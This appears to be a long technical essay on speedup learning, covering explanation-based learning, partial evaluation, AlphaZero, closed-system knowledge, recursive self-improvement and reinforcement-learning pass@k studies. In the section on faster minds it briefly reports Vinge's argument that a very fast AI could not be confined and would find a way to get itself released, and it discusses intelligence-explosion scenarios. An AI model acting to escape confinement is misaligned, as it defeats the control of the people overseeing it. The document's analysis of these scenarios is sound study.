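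Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom later proposed restricting how Soar's rules could describe a situation, so that the time needed to match a rule would grow only in proportion to its number of conditions. This prevents the explosion in matching time, but programmers have to represent some tasks less conveniently, and Soar may need more rules to cover the same cases. Robert Doorenbos worked on the slowdown that comes from having many rules, rather than from individual rules that are slow to match. In his 1995 thesis, he improved the matching algorithm enough for several Soar programs to learn more than 100,000 rules each with little or no slowdown. Better engineering can therefore solve part of the utility problem, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular rule is worth storing.

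### The limit on partial evaluation

In *Explanation-Based Generalisation = Partial Evaluation* (1988), Frank van Harmelen and Alan Bundy connected explanation-based learning with partial evaluation, an established technique for speeding up programs. Partial evaluation takes a program and some of its input, does whatever work depends only on that input, and produces a specialized program that takes the rest of the input. For example, given a program that raises *x* to the power *n*, and the value 5 for *n*, it produces a program that multiplies five copies of *x* together. The new program doesn't have to count how many multiplications remain.

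An EBL program does much the same with its domain theory, except that the training example determines which line of reasoning it follows, whereas an ordinary partial evaluator tries to cover them all.

The comparison is useful because a theorem limits how much speed partial evaluation can add. In their 1993 textbook, *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation*, Neil Jones, Carsten Gomard and Peter Sestoft show that the standard kind gives at most a linear speedup, meaning a constant factor.

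1. Fix the known part of the input, and let the partial evaluator finish its work.
2. Because it finished, there is some number *K* such that it never did more than *K* operations in advance between one operation it left for later and the next.
3. The original program performs all the operations that the specialized program does, plus at most *K* others for each of them.
4. The original program therefore takes at most about *K* + 1 times as long, whatever the rest of the input.

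*K* can depend on the known input. Suppose a simple program looks for a ten-letter word in a long text by checking for it at every position. In the worst case, it makes about ten letter comparisons per position. After some preparation by hand, a partial evaluator can turn it into a program that makes at most about two comparisons per letter of text. The speedup is larger for longer words, but for any given word it doesn't grow with the length of the text.

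The proof assumes that the partial evaluator only performs operations early or leaves them for later, and that it doesn't detect unnecessary or repeated operations. A plain cache violates the assumption about repeated operations. In the Fibonacci series, each number is the sum of the previous two. A program that computes the fortieth number by applying this definition recursively makes 331,160,281 calls, counting the first. If it stores each answer the first time it gets one, it makes 79. With the cache, the number of calls grows linearly instead of exponentially, because the original program kept repeating work.

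Explanation-based learning can also escape the limit by changing the order of search, because the theorem covers the shortening of a derivation but not a change in search order. A program that tries its new rule first may avoid thousands of wrong turns on the way to the right derivation. The algebra program's reduction from nine steps to one therefore gives little idea of how much learned rules might help a planner. The planner's gain is also hard to predict, because the rule may lead it into new wrong turns.

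### Learning speed from solved problems

Prasad Tadepalli and Balas Natarajan asked when a program can reliably achieve a large speedup. In *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions* (1996), they give a learner the operators of a domain and a supply of random problems, each solved by a teacher. The learner must produce a fast problem solver that, with high probability, solves nearly all further problems from the same source. Both learning and solving must take polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

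Dietterich uses a counting argument to estimate how many examples an inductive program might need. Suppose the program is choosing among a million fast problem solvers. If a solver fails on more than 5% of problems, its chance of solving *m* random problems in a row is less than 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>. Even if all million solvers were this bad, the chance that any of them would solve all *m* is less than 1,000,000 × 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>, which falls below 5% when *m* reaches 328. So if the program finds a solver that gets 328 random problems right, we can be at least 95% confident that this solver will fail on no more than 5% of future problems.

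The learner still has to find such a solver quickly, which is the harder part. Tadepalli and Natarajan proved that, under certain conditions, it can do so for both control rules and macro-operators like Korf's. They demonstrated their methods on symbolic integration and the Eight Puzzle.

The teacher's solutions matter because finding them without help could take exponential time. By Dietterich's test, solutions the learner could have found by searching add nothing to its knowledge, but without them it might take too long to learn at all. The guarantee allows some failures and applies only to problems from the same source as the examples. To remain correct on every problem, a program would have to keep its slow method as a fallback.

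### The fastest program of all

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method that, in one sense, no other method can beat by more than a constant factor. It applies to problems whose solutions are quick to check, and works by running every possible program at once. Each program gets a share of the computer's time that halves with every extra bit of its length. The method checks each program's output and stops at the first correct solution.

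If the fastest program for a kind of problem is 100 bits long, Levin's method gives it about one part in 2<sup>100</sup> of the running time, and so takes about 10<sup>30</sup> times as long as that program. This factor does not grow with the size of the problem, so the method's running time grows at the same rate as the fastest program's.

Marcus Hutter reduced the factor to five in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). His algorithm searches systematically for proofs that a program solves the problem correctly within a certain time, and runs the program with the best proven time. But the search adds time that doesn't depend on the size of the problem and grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the search would take on the order of 2<sup>1000</sup> steps, a number with 302 digits.

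On sufficiently large problems, then, no method with a proof behind it could speed up Hutter's algorithm more than about fivefold. Nobody uses the algorithm, because no problem that anyone wants to solve is anywhere near large enough. Levin's and Hutter's methods show that a constant factor can be large enough to matter more than anything else. Computer scientists often dismiss constant factors because growth rates usually matter more, as in the chess arithmetic above. Almost all the practical value of compilation comes from avoiding computation that these theories count as constant.

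### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the most famous program to have gained its skill from the rules of a game alone. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind announced it in 2017 and described it in *Science* the following year. They gave it the rules of chess, shogi or Go, with no human games and no advice on strategy.

AlphaZero has a neural network that estimates who will win from a given position and assigns a probability to each move. A search uses these estimates to decide which lines of play to explore, and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. AlphaZero plays against itself using this search, then trains the network to predict the moves the search favored and the results of the games. The next search starts from better estimates, so it finds better moves, and the process repeats.

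AlphaZero's training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated on 5,000 specialized processors. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6, and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing which positions to examine and judging them well.

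With unlimited time, AlphaZero could have played at least as well by search alone, so by this test its training added only speed. The network stores results of the search, much as a chunk stores the result of a subgoal. But a chunk follows from the rules that produced it, while the network's estimates are guesses that generalize from millions of positions. Like AlphaZero, LEX used induction to speed up a search that was already complete in principle.

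It is hard to say how large AlphaZero's speedup is. If a game lasts 80 moves, counting both sides, with 35 choices at each move, there are more than 10<sup>123</sup> lines of play. Dividing that number by the number of positions AlphaZero examines would give an absurdly large and misleading figure, because an exhaustive search would play perfectly and AlphaZero doesn't. Selection sort can be compared directly with the crude program it replaces because both give the same answers, but AlphaZero gives good approximations to answers that nobody has computed.

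An experiment with its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, gives a better idea of how much of the benefit of search the network had learned. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 at Go with search, and 3,055 when the network chose moves without looking ahead. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 searched extensively and was rated only slightly higher than the network alone, at 3,144. Training had replaced most of what the older program got from searching, but adding search to the network still raised its rating by over 2,000 points.

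In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how far a trained network could replace search in chess. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations of positions from ten million games. Without any search, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, a level that few grandmasters exceed. Stockfish had done the searching beforehand, and the network could apply what it learned from the results to positions that were not in its training data.

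AlphaZero's approach also works outside board games. Google DeepMind adapted it to mathematics in AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean and learns from those it finds. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the one that the fewest contestants solved.

Another descendant, AlphaDev, learned to write sorting programs by playing a game. Each move added a machine instruction to a program, and AlphaDev was rewarded for programs that sorted correctly and quickly. In 2023, Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues reported that its routines for short lists were up to 70% faster than those in a standard C++ library, which then adopted AlphaDev's. For lists of more than 250,000 items, which the library sorted using these routines as components, the gain was about 1.7%. Programmers had long ago brought the number of comparisons close to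 its theoretical minimum, so AlphaDev could improve only constant factors.

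## Whether a closed system can gain knowledge

A closed system receives no information from outside after it starts. AlphaZero, for example, received the rules of chess and no further information about the game, so everything it worked out was already implicit in what it started with. In 1986 Dietterich thought a closed system could do more than become faster, but in the rewritten chapter he offered a proof that it could not.

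### A program that believes at random

The 1986 answer depends on an imaginary program called HL, short for "hash learner". HL draws a string of random bits and tries to read it as a sentence of logic. If the string isn't a sentence, or contradicts HL's existing beliefs, HL discards it. Otherwise HL adds the sentence to its beliefs and draws again.

Suppose HL draws "Fido is a dog" before it has any beliefs about Fido. It will believe this sentence and reject "Fido is not a dog" if it draws that later. If it had drawn the second sentence first, it would have believed the opposite. Either way, it can now answer a question that it couldn't answer before, and it can still answer all its old questions because it never gives up a belief. HL therefore meets both conditions of the 1986 definition, and Dietterich classed it as a nondeductive learner that needs no input.

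Dietterich thought a real program, AM, shared many of HL's properties. Douglas Lenat wrote AM in the 1970s to explore elementary mathematics. It started with about a hundred concepts, mostly about sets, and made new ones by altering and combining them. It arrived at the idea of a prime number and conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. AM could not prove this, but made an inductive leap from a pattern in examples it had computed itself. Dietterich wrote that AM "knows more when it finishes than it does when it starts".

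AM's conjecture is true, though, while HL's belief about Fido is as likely to be false as true. Suppose HL can express only ten separate facts, and each sentence it draws is equally likely to affirm or deny one of them. It will end up with ten beliefs. On average five will be true, and the chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024. HL can then learn nothing more, because every sentence it draws will repeat or contradict a belief it already has.

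The definition counts all ten opinions as knowledge. Dietterich accepts in the later chapter that knowledge in his sense "can be completely inaccurate", because an observer ascribes it to the system without checking it against the system's surroundings. Most people say that someone knows something only if it is true. HL gains beliefs without being told anything, but that gives no reason to think that a closed system can gain true beliefs more often than by chance.

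### The proof that input is necessary

The proof in the later chapter needs little more than the test of unlimited time and memory.

1. Take a system that receives no input and is deterministic, which means that its present state fixes its next one.
2. To find out what it knows today, let it run until further computing would make no difference to its behaviour.
3. To find out what it knows next year, do the same from the state it will be in by then.
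4. Nothing enters from outside, so the run that starts today will pass through next year's state on its way. Both runs therefore end in the same place.
5. The system will thus know next year exactly what it knows today. It may be closer to the end of the run, because it has stored some results.

In a footnote to the chapter, Dietterich counts any genuine source of nondeterminism, such as the computer's clock, as an input. By this definition, HL's random bits come from outside, so HL is not a closed system and not the counterexample it appears to be.

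This ruling would not be enough without the new test. Suppose a pseudorandom number generator, which is only a program, supplies HL's bits instead. HL is then deterministic and closed, yet it still acquires beliefs about Fido that don't follow from anything it believed at the start. It gains knowledge under the 1986 rule of deductive closure, but under the new test it knew from the start that Fido was a dog, because it was always going to end up believing so.

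The two answers are therefore compatible. A closed system can come to believe things that don't follow from its earlier beliefs, as Dietterich argued in 1986. If it is also deterministic, it can come to believe only what it was already bound to believe, as he later argued. The later claim is little more than a statement of what "closed" and "deterministic" mean, so it is secure but implies very little about how well such a system might perform.

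The proof also assumes that the program's conclusions eventually stop changing. A program that reversed its conclusion about Fido every day would never reach a point at which more computing made no difference, so the test wouldn't assign it any belief about him. HL avoids this problem because it never drops a belief.

Counting randomness as input is reasonable, but random bits are not evidence. They have no connection with Fido, so they can't make a belief about him more likely to be true. They can help a program search for something it can recognize. To find the factors of 8,051, for example, a program might try divisors at random until it hits 83 or 97, which it recognizes as a factor because the division leaves no remainder. The random numbers affect only the order in which it tries the divisors, and trying them in sequence would also work.

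A harder case is a system that already holds evidence when it is cut off. Suppose AQ11 had been given its descriptions of diseased soybean plants, then disconnected before it began to generalize. It would still have produced its rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, and they would have worked on plants it had never seen. The rules don't follow logically from the descriptions, but they are far more accurate than chance. A closed system can therefore gain true beliefs about the outside world if it already held the evidence for them when it was closed. Language models are in much the same position once they have finished training on human text.

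### How much a closed program can come to contain

Another version of the argument uses description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a pattern is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest program that prints them is about as long as the list of results.

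Suppose a closed deterministic program is *L* bits long, including any data it starts with. Its state after *t* steps depends only on the program and on *t*, so anyone can describe that state by giving the program and the number *t*. Writing *t* in binary takes about log<sub>2</sub> *t* bits, and we need a few more to mark where the number ends and to explain how to run the program. The complexity of the state is therefore at most about

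*L* + log<sub>2</sub> *t*.

The second term grows extremely slowly. A program that takes a billion steps a second for a year can add about 55 bits, roughly the storage needed for seven letters of text. If it had been running since the Big Bang, it could have added about 89 bits.

This limits what a closed system can learn. A directory of 100,000 random seven-digit telephone numbers has a complexity of about 2.3 million bits, so a short closed program can't produce it in any reasonable time. The program could print every possible directory in turn and eventually reach the right one, but by then *t* would be a number about 2.3 million bits long. The program also couldn't identify which directory was the right one.

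Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, applied this reasoning to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a system's improvements to itself help it make the next ones. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he asked a mailing list for a simulation of agents that make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out simulations in which the agents receive outside advice or an external test selects the best of many random changes. Three months later he posted a small self-improving program of his own, which he called "rather trivial", and a draft paper with formal definitions.

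Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports these definitions. A goal is a function that gives a score to every possible output. A program has that goal if more running time can raise its score and never lowers it. A self-improving program writes a second program that scores higher on the same goal, the second writes a third, and so on without end. The proof of the limit resembles the one above. Anyone who has the first program and the number *n* can recover the *n*th program by running each one to get the next, so the complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. A million rewrites add about 20 bits.

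Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain only a very limited amount of knowledge in practice. This doesn't follow, because complexity doesn't measure how much a program can do. A table of the best move in every chess position would have more than 10<sup>40</sup> entries, and a player who used it would never make a losing mistake. Yet its complexity is tiny, because a program of a few pages could compute it from the rules, given enough time. The telephone directory has a much higher complexity but would be no help at chess. The shortest Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis also has low complexity, because we can describe it in a few pages as the first proof that an exhaustive search would find.

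In *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says the word "complexity" is misleading because it "conjures up the image of a huge machine with incomprehensibly many gears". The technical term refers only to a program's length, not its running time. Dietterich's test also leaves out running time, so the two arguments unsurprisingly agree about closed systems. Neither can account for the gains that measures for bounded observers were designed to capture.

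A commenter on the post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* restates the argument without the technical term, as the claim that a machine can build only machines it could simulate and so has no reason to build them. The commenter agrees that this is right in a sense if time is unlimited, but points out that the new machine may run much faster than the simulation.

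Yampolskiy also offers a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, and it then rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting was a step towards the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. But the proof only works if "can" means "can with unlimited time." A program that can't solve the problem within an hour could, without contradiction, spend a week rewriting itself and then solve the problem in ten minutes.

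*A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes messages in which Mahoney says that self-improvement must not use "external information not available at the start". By that standard he excluded machine learning, human education and evolution, but included books about how to write books. Denis, another member of the list, had objected that a program that rewrites itself is not substantially different from one that changes its data. Mahoney agreed, and conceded that his definitions did not distinguish self-improvement from an ordinary program that would do better with more time.

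### One attempt and 256 attempts

Researchers who train language models disagree about a practical version of the same question. A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers often improve a base model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or, if the task is to write code, runs tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. Models trained this way do much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether they have acquired new abilities or just need fewer attempts to reach answers that they would sometimes have reached before.

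One way to tell these apart is to give the base model more attempts. The measure pass@*k* is the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in *k* attempts. If it has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>256</sup>, or about 92%. A problem that seems far too hard for the model after one attempt may therefore be one it can usually solve given enough attempts.

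Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt. After training, it has a 60% chance on the first and a 0.01% chance on the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 1% to about 30%. Its average pass@256 falls from 92% to about 51%, because in 256 attempts it almost always solves the first problem but has only a 2.5% chance of solving the second.

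Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each mathematics problem. The trained versions solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. The same happened on programming problems and on mathematics problems with pictures, where the starting models had already learned to follow instructions.

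They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it as training went on. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
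| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training made the model about four times as likely to solve a training problem on the first attempt, but the number it could solve in 256 attempts slowly fell. On new problems, the trained model still solved only 28% in one attempt, while the base model could solve 69% given enough attempts. Six training algorithms all left a gap of more than 40 points between these two measures.

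Yue and colleagues looked at which problems each model solved, as well as how many. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and its trained version 19, all of which were among the 23. The result was similar on a set of programming problems, where the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved.

A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of these at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The researchers also considered whether the trained models did worse over many attempts only because their answers had become less varied. Adding randomness until the trained models'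 answers were as varied as the base model's helped slightly, but the base model still did better.

Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, it beat its base model at every number of attempts. In Dietterich's terms, this looks like learning from what somebody else supplies, whereas reinforcement learning in these experiments looks mostly like symbol-level learning.

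### Evidence that training can reach further

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion later in 2025, in *ProRL*. They thought earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. When given many attempts at each problem, the trained model still outperformed the original on a range of tasks, including some that the original had failed every time. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. First-attempt scores rose by about 55 percentage points on logic puzzles, compared with about 15 in mathematics. On some mathematics tests where the original had already been strong, the results over many attempts resembled those of Yue and colleagues.

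These results are compatible. Reinforcement learning can start only from successes, but success on easy problems may make a model more likely to solve harder ones, giving it new successes to learn from. This has more chance to happen in a long run on varied problems than in a few hundred steps on competition mathematics. The Nvidia model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before the experiment began, so it had more to build on than a plain base model.

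Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why a problem that a model never solves contributes nothing to its training. In a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, each scoring 1 or 0. The method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so training favours the successful one. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so all the results are zero and the problem doesn't change the model. When each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail about 92% of the time.

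Cai and colleagues tried to supply the missing successes. They gave each of five models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 256 attempts at every training problem to find the problems it could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. They picked ten of each kind, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to those twenty, and then returned to reinforcement learning. They did this three times. On three mathematics tests, this raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

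A small amount of outside help seems to have done what practice alone did not, but this comparison can't show how much the teacher contributed, because the second method also changed the choice of practice problems. Results for ordinary training also varied widely around the average. Ordinary training cut a Llama model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4% on one test, but raised Qwen3-8B's from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, slightly more than the method with the teacher did.

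Some of the apparent growth in ability may also have come from learning to answer under the study's test conditions. One of the five models, a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and 16.7% of them within 256 attempts. DeepSeek had reported that the same model solved 86% with one attempt per problem. The study's test conditions must have prevented the model from showing most of what it could do, perhaps by cutting off long answers.

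Andrew Zhao and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the study by Yue's group, removed the human-written problems in *Absolute Zero* (2025). They had a language model write its own exercises about short computer programs. In each exercise, the model had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program to fit some examples. A Python interpreter ran the programs and checked the answers. The model started with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. It received the highest reward for setting exercises that it rarely solved, and none for those it never or always solved. The training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on standard programming and mathematics tests by about 10 points.

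That is a large improvement to get from exercises the model made itself, but speed alone could raise the score on single attempts. The model also began with what it had learned from a great deal of human code and mathematics.

All these experiments used models that are small by current standards. It's hard to believe that any base model could have produced Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 256 attempts, or even a billion. Whether training mostly gives small models new abilities or quicker access to ones they already have, larger systems that combine training with long searches and a proof checker can get far beyond what a base model would produce in any practical number of attempts.

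### Where the checker stands

A higher pass@256 isn't necessarily a gain in knowledge by Dietterich's test, because he allows unlimited time, and with unlimited attempts the difference between models disappears. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, however small. Given enough attempts and enough room, it will write every possible string, including a correct answer to every problem that has one. By this standard, neither reinforcement learning nor a teacher could ever add to what a model can solve.

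Yue and colleagues recognize the difficulty and reply that their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts. At each step, their sampling method also kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so some strings were out of reach in their experiments. But this makes the result depend on a setting that the experimenters chose. The limit of 256 attempts is also a choice, and the result depends heavily on it. AlphaZero's untrained network would hardly ever have beaten a strong opponent in 256 games, so by this standard its training gave it a new ability as well as speed.

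Writing every string doesn't mean that a model knows every answer, because it also writes the wrong ones, like the program that prints every telephone directory. Dietterich's test concerns what a system would finally do, so to apply it we have to specify how the system picks one answer.

Suppose a system attempts a problem many times and chooses its most common answer. On one problem, 30% of its attempts give 12, only 1% give the correct answer, 73, and the rest are scattered. More attempts make it more certain to choose 12. If reinforcement learning then makes 73 the most common answer, the system will choose 73 with enough attempts. Its knowledge has changed, and the change came from whatever marked 73 as correct during training.

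Now suppose the system includes the checker. It can keep making attempts until the checker accepts one, so it would eventually have reached 73 even without training. Training therefore adds knowledge to the model but only makes the combined system faster, just as practice added knowledge to LEX's heuristics module but not to LEX as a whole.

The checker plays the same role for a language model as the examples did for Rosenbloom and Aasman's generator of unbelieved statements. The knowledge the model can gain therefore depends on where the checker's verdicts come from.

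A Python interpreter or a proof checker is a fixed program whose verdicts follow from its rules, so it can be part of a closed system. A model that practises against it is working out the consequences of those rules. An answer key, by contrast, contains answers that people had to work out and supply, and it covers only the problems it lists. When training on 2,000 problems improves a model's answers to other problems, the model has generalized from the verdicts, much as ID3 generalizes from labelled objects. If a verdict depends on an experiment, such as a test of whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, the system has to get that verdict from the world.

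Some systems can check their answers only against other answers of their own. In *TTRL* (2025), Yuxin Zuo and colleagues trained a model on problems without giving it the answers, and rewarded it for matching its own most common answer. This more than doubled its first-attempt score on AIME 2024. After training, the model also did better on single attempts than it had by voting before training. The method works when correct answers tend to agree and mistakes vary, as they often do in a model that has learned from a lot of human mathematics. When the most common answer is wrong, as with the 12 above, the same training would make the mistake more frequent.

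HL also checks new sentences only against what it already holds. It does no better than chance because its first beliefs were random.

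## Whether repeated speedup can run away

By Dietterich's test, a closed, deterministic system that keeps making itself faster never learns anything. It could still outpace everyone else if each speedup made the next one come sooner. Several writers have argued that such gains could multiply without limit within a few years. Critics have replied that the process would stall almost immediately, or that speed would not help a mind much if it lacked the right abilities to begin with.

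### Faster designers of faster computers

Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … has infinitely many terms but adds up to only four, so on this schedule computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

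Yudkowsky published this schedule in 1996. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes it as a succinct argument for what he calls a speed explosion, though he notes that Yudkowsky has since marked the article obsolete.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had made a similar argument eleven years earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined people buying artificial computer scientists, who would then make computers cheaper. He described the process with two equations:

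d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Here *c* is the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, and *x* is the amount of computing a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the yearly spending on artificial scientists, as a fraction of what matching the human community would cost at the starting price. The first equation means the community grows faster when people spend more or computing gets cheaper. The second means computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of scientists. Solomonoff chose *A* so that the human community alone would double *x* every four years.

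In these equations, *c* becomes infinite after a finite time, however small the spending *R*. This takes between four and five years if *R* is 1, about 11 years if *R* is 0.1, and a little over 21 years if *R* is 0.01. Spending a hundred times less therefore adds only about 17 years.

Solomonoff didn't expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer hold. But he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

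Even that would require computer hardware to improve very quickly. According to Solomonoff's equations, by the time *c* reaches 100, a dollar buys about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start, an improvement that would have taken 52 years at the old rate. By then, the price of computing is halving every two weeks. Solomonoff pointed out that past progress had depended on radically new technologies, such as transistors and then integrated circuits. He admitted that the only basis for expecting further technologies that nobody had discovered yet was "a faith based on performance of the past".

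In his equations, the artificial scientists become more numerous but not more intelligent. Chalmers distinguishes the speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. He considers the two logically independent, and stipulates that a machine does not become more intelligent just by becoming faster. But he thinks they would work well together. If a machine could produce a successor that was twice as fast and 10% more intelligent within two years of its own subjective time, and each successor could do the same, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years.

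Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed and intelligence. But he argues that human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so both could still go far beyond the human level in a fairly short time.

### What a faster mind could do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do what a human mind does, only much faster. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes the tasks such a mind could do directly from those it could do indirectly. A fast mind might be unable to have certain ideas itself, but it could use its extra time to build a mind that could. On this view, speed is enough to eventually lead to the other kinds of ability.

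Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, supposed that somebody builds a human-level AI and runs the same software ten years later on hardware 1,000 times as fast. He worked out that it could take a college course, including the homework, in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought that speed alone would give a much less interesting result than a better mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a fast human-level mind "weakly superhuman" and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He still considered such a mind unsafe. He argued that people could not confine a mind that thought a million times faster than they did, because over years of its own time it would find a way to get itself released.

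Hall made a similar point about chimpanzees, which learn but will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, however long they work on it. Both examples are about computational closure, or what a system would do with unlimited time. Speed lets a mind reach the limits of its closure sooner but doesn't extend them, so a faster dog still won't discover algebra if its closure doesn't include algebra.

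A fast human-level mind would not necessarily be similarly limited. Bostrom's argument works only if the fast mind can eventually design a better one, which depends on the mind. Hall thought there might be a threshold, which he called universality, above which a mind can improve itself without limit. He wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 would improve itself exponentially.

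Nobody has tested this, and IQ is a crude measure for it. Hall's better evidence is the scientific community, which has kept learning for centuries with no obvious upper limit. He reasoned that if people can build one human-level AI, they can build a community of them, and concluded that unlimited improvement is possible. But he thought it would need many AI systems at the level of research scientists, because a single scientist, even one who never aged, might become too set in his ways to accept a new theory.

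This last worry may not apply to a machine. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a single fast system could try different approaches at different times, but somebody would have to build it so that its approaches really differed. In an answer published by Edge, Bostrom wrote that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter even more than faster hardware.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter considered who would notice a speedup in a society living inside a computer simulation. If somebody moved the whole simulation, including its laboratories and clocks, to a computer that runs 1,000 times as fast, the inhabitants and everything around them would speed up equally. They would not notice the change unless they looked at the outside world, which would seem to have slowed down. People outside would see 1,000 years of the society's history go by in one year.

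A speedup is therefore always relative to something that hasn't sped up. This doesn't affect a mathematician in the simulation, who needs only paper and time, but a chemist in the simulation who needs results from a real laboratory now waits 1,000 times as long for each one in simulated time.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A system that makes itself faster may not be able to keep doing so. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into machine code that a computer can run. An optimizing compiler also tries to make the machine code fast. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, so it can compile its own source. Yudkowsky's essay *Recursion, Magic* considers why an optimizing compiler that compiles itself doesn't improve endlessly.

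Suppose a team has just written the source of a new optimizing compiler, but has only an old compiler that doesn't optimize.

1. The old compiler translates the new source into program A. A optimizes whatever it compiles, but nothing has optimized A itself, so it is slow. It takes 60 seconds to compile its own source.
2. The output of that run is program B, an optimized version of the same compiler. B takes 40 seconds to compile the source.
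3. B follows the same instructions as A, only faster, so it translates the source into the same machine code as A did. The output is B again.

Every later pass also gives B. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, use this to test their work by building the compiler three times in succession and checking that the second and third versions are identical.

The first pass of self-compilation saved a third of the time, and the second saved nothing. An optimizing compiler must not change what a program does, so when compiler A compiles its own source to produce compiler B, B must emit the same code as A. Another pass would help only if the compiler's optimization methods improved, and compilation preserves those methods. Self-compilation is therefore a pure case of symbol-level learning, and its speedup ends after one step.

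### Partial evaluators that specialize themselves

Partial evaluation gives a formal version of this argument, with a few more steps before the end. A partial evaluator, usually called *mix*, specializes a program to part of its input.

In 1971 Yoshihiko Futamura worked out what would happen if the program was an interpreter. An interpreter takes a program and its data, and carries out the program's instructions on the data without first translating them into machine code. *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (Williams and Perugini, 2016) explains his three results step by step.

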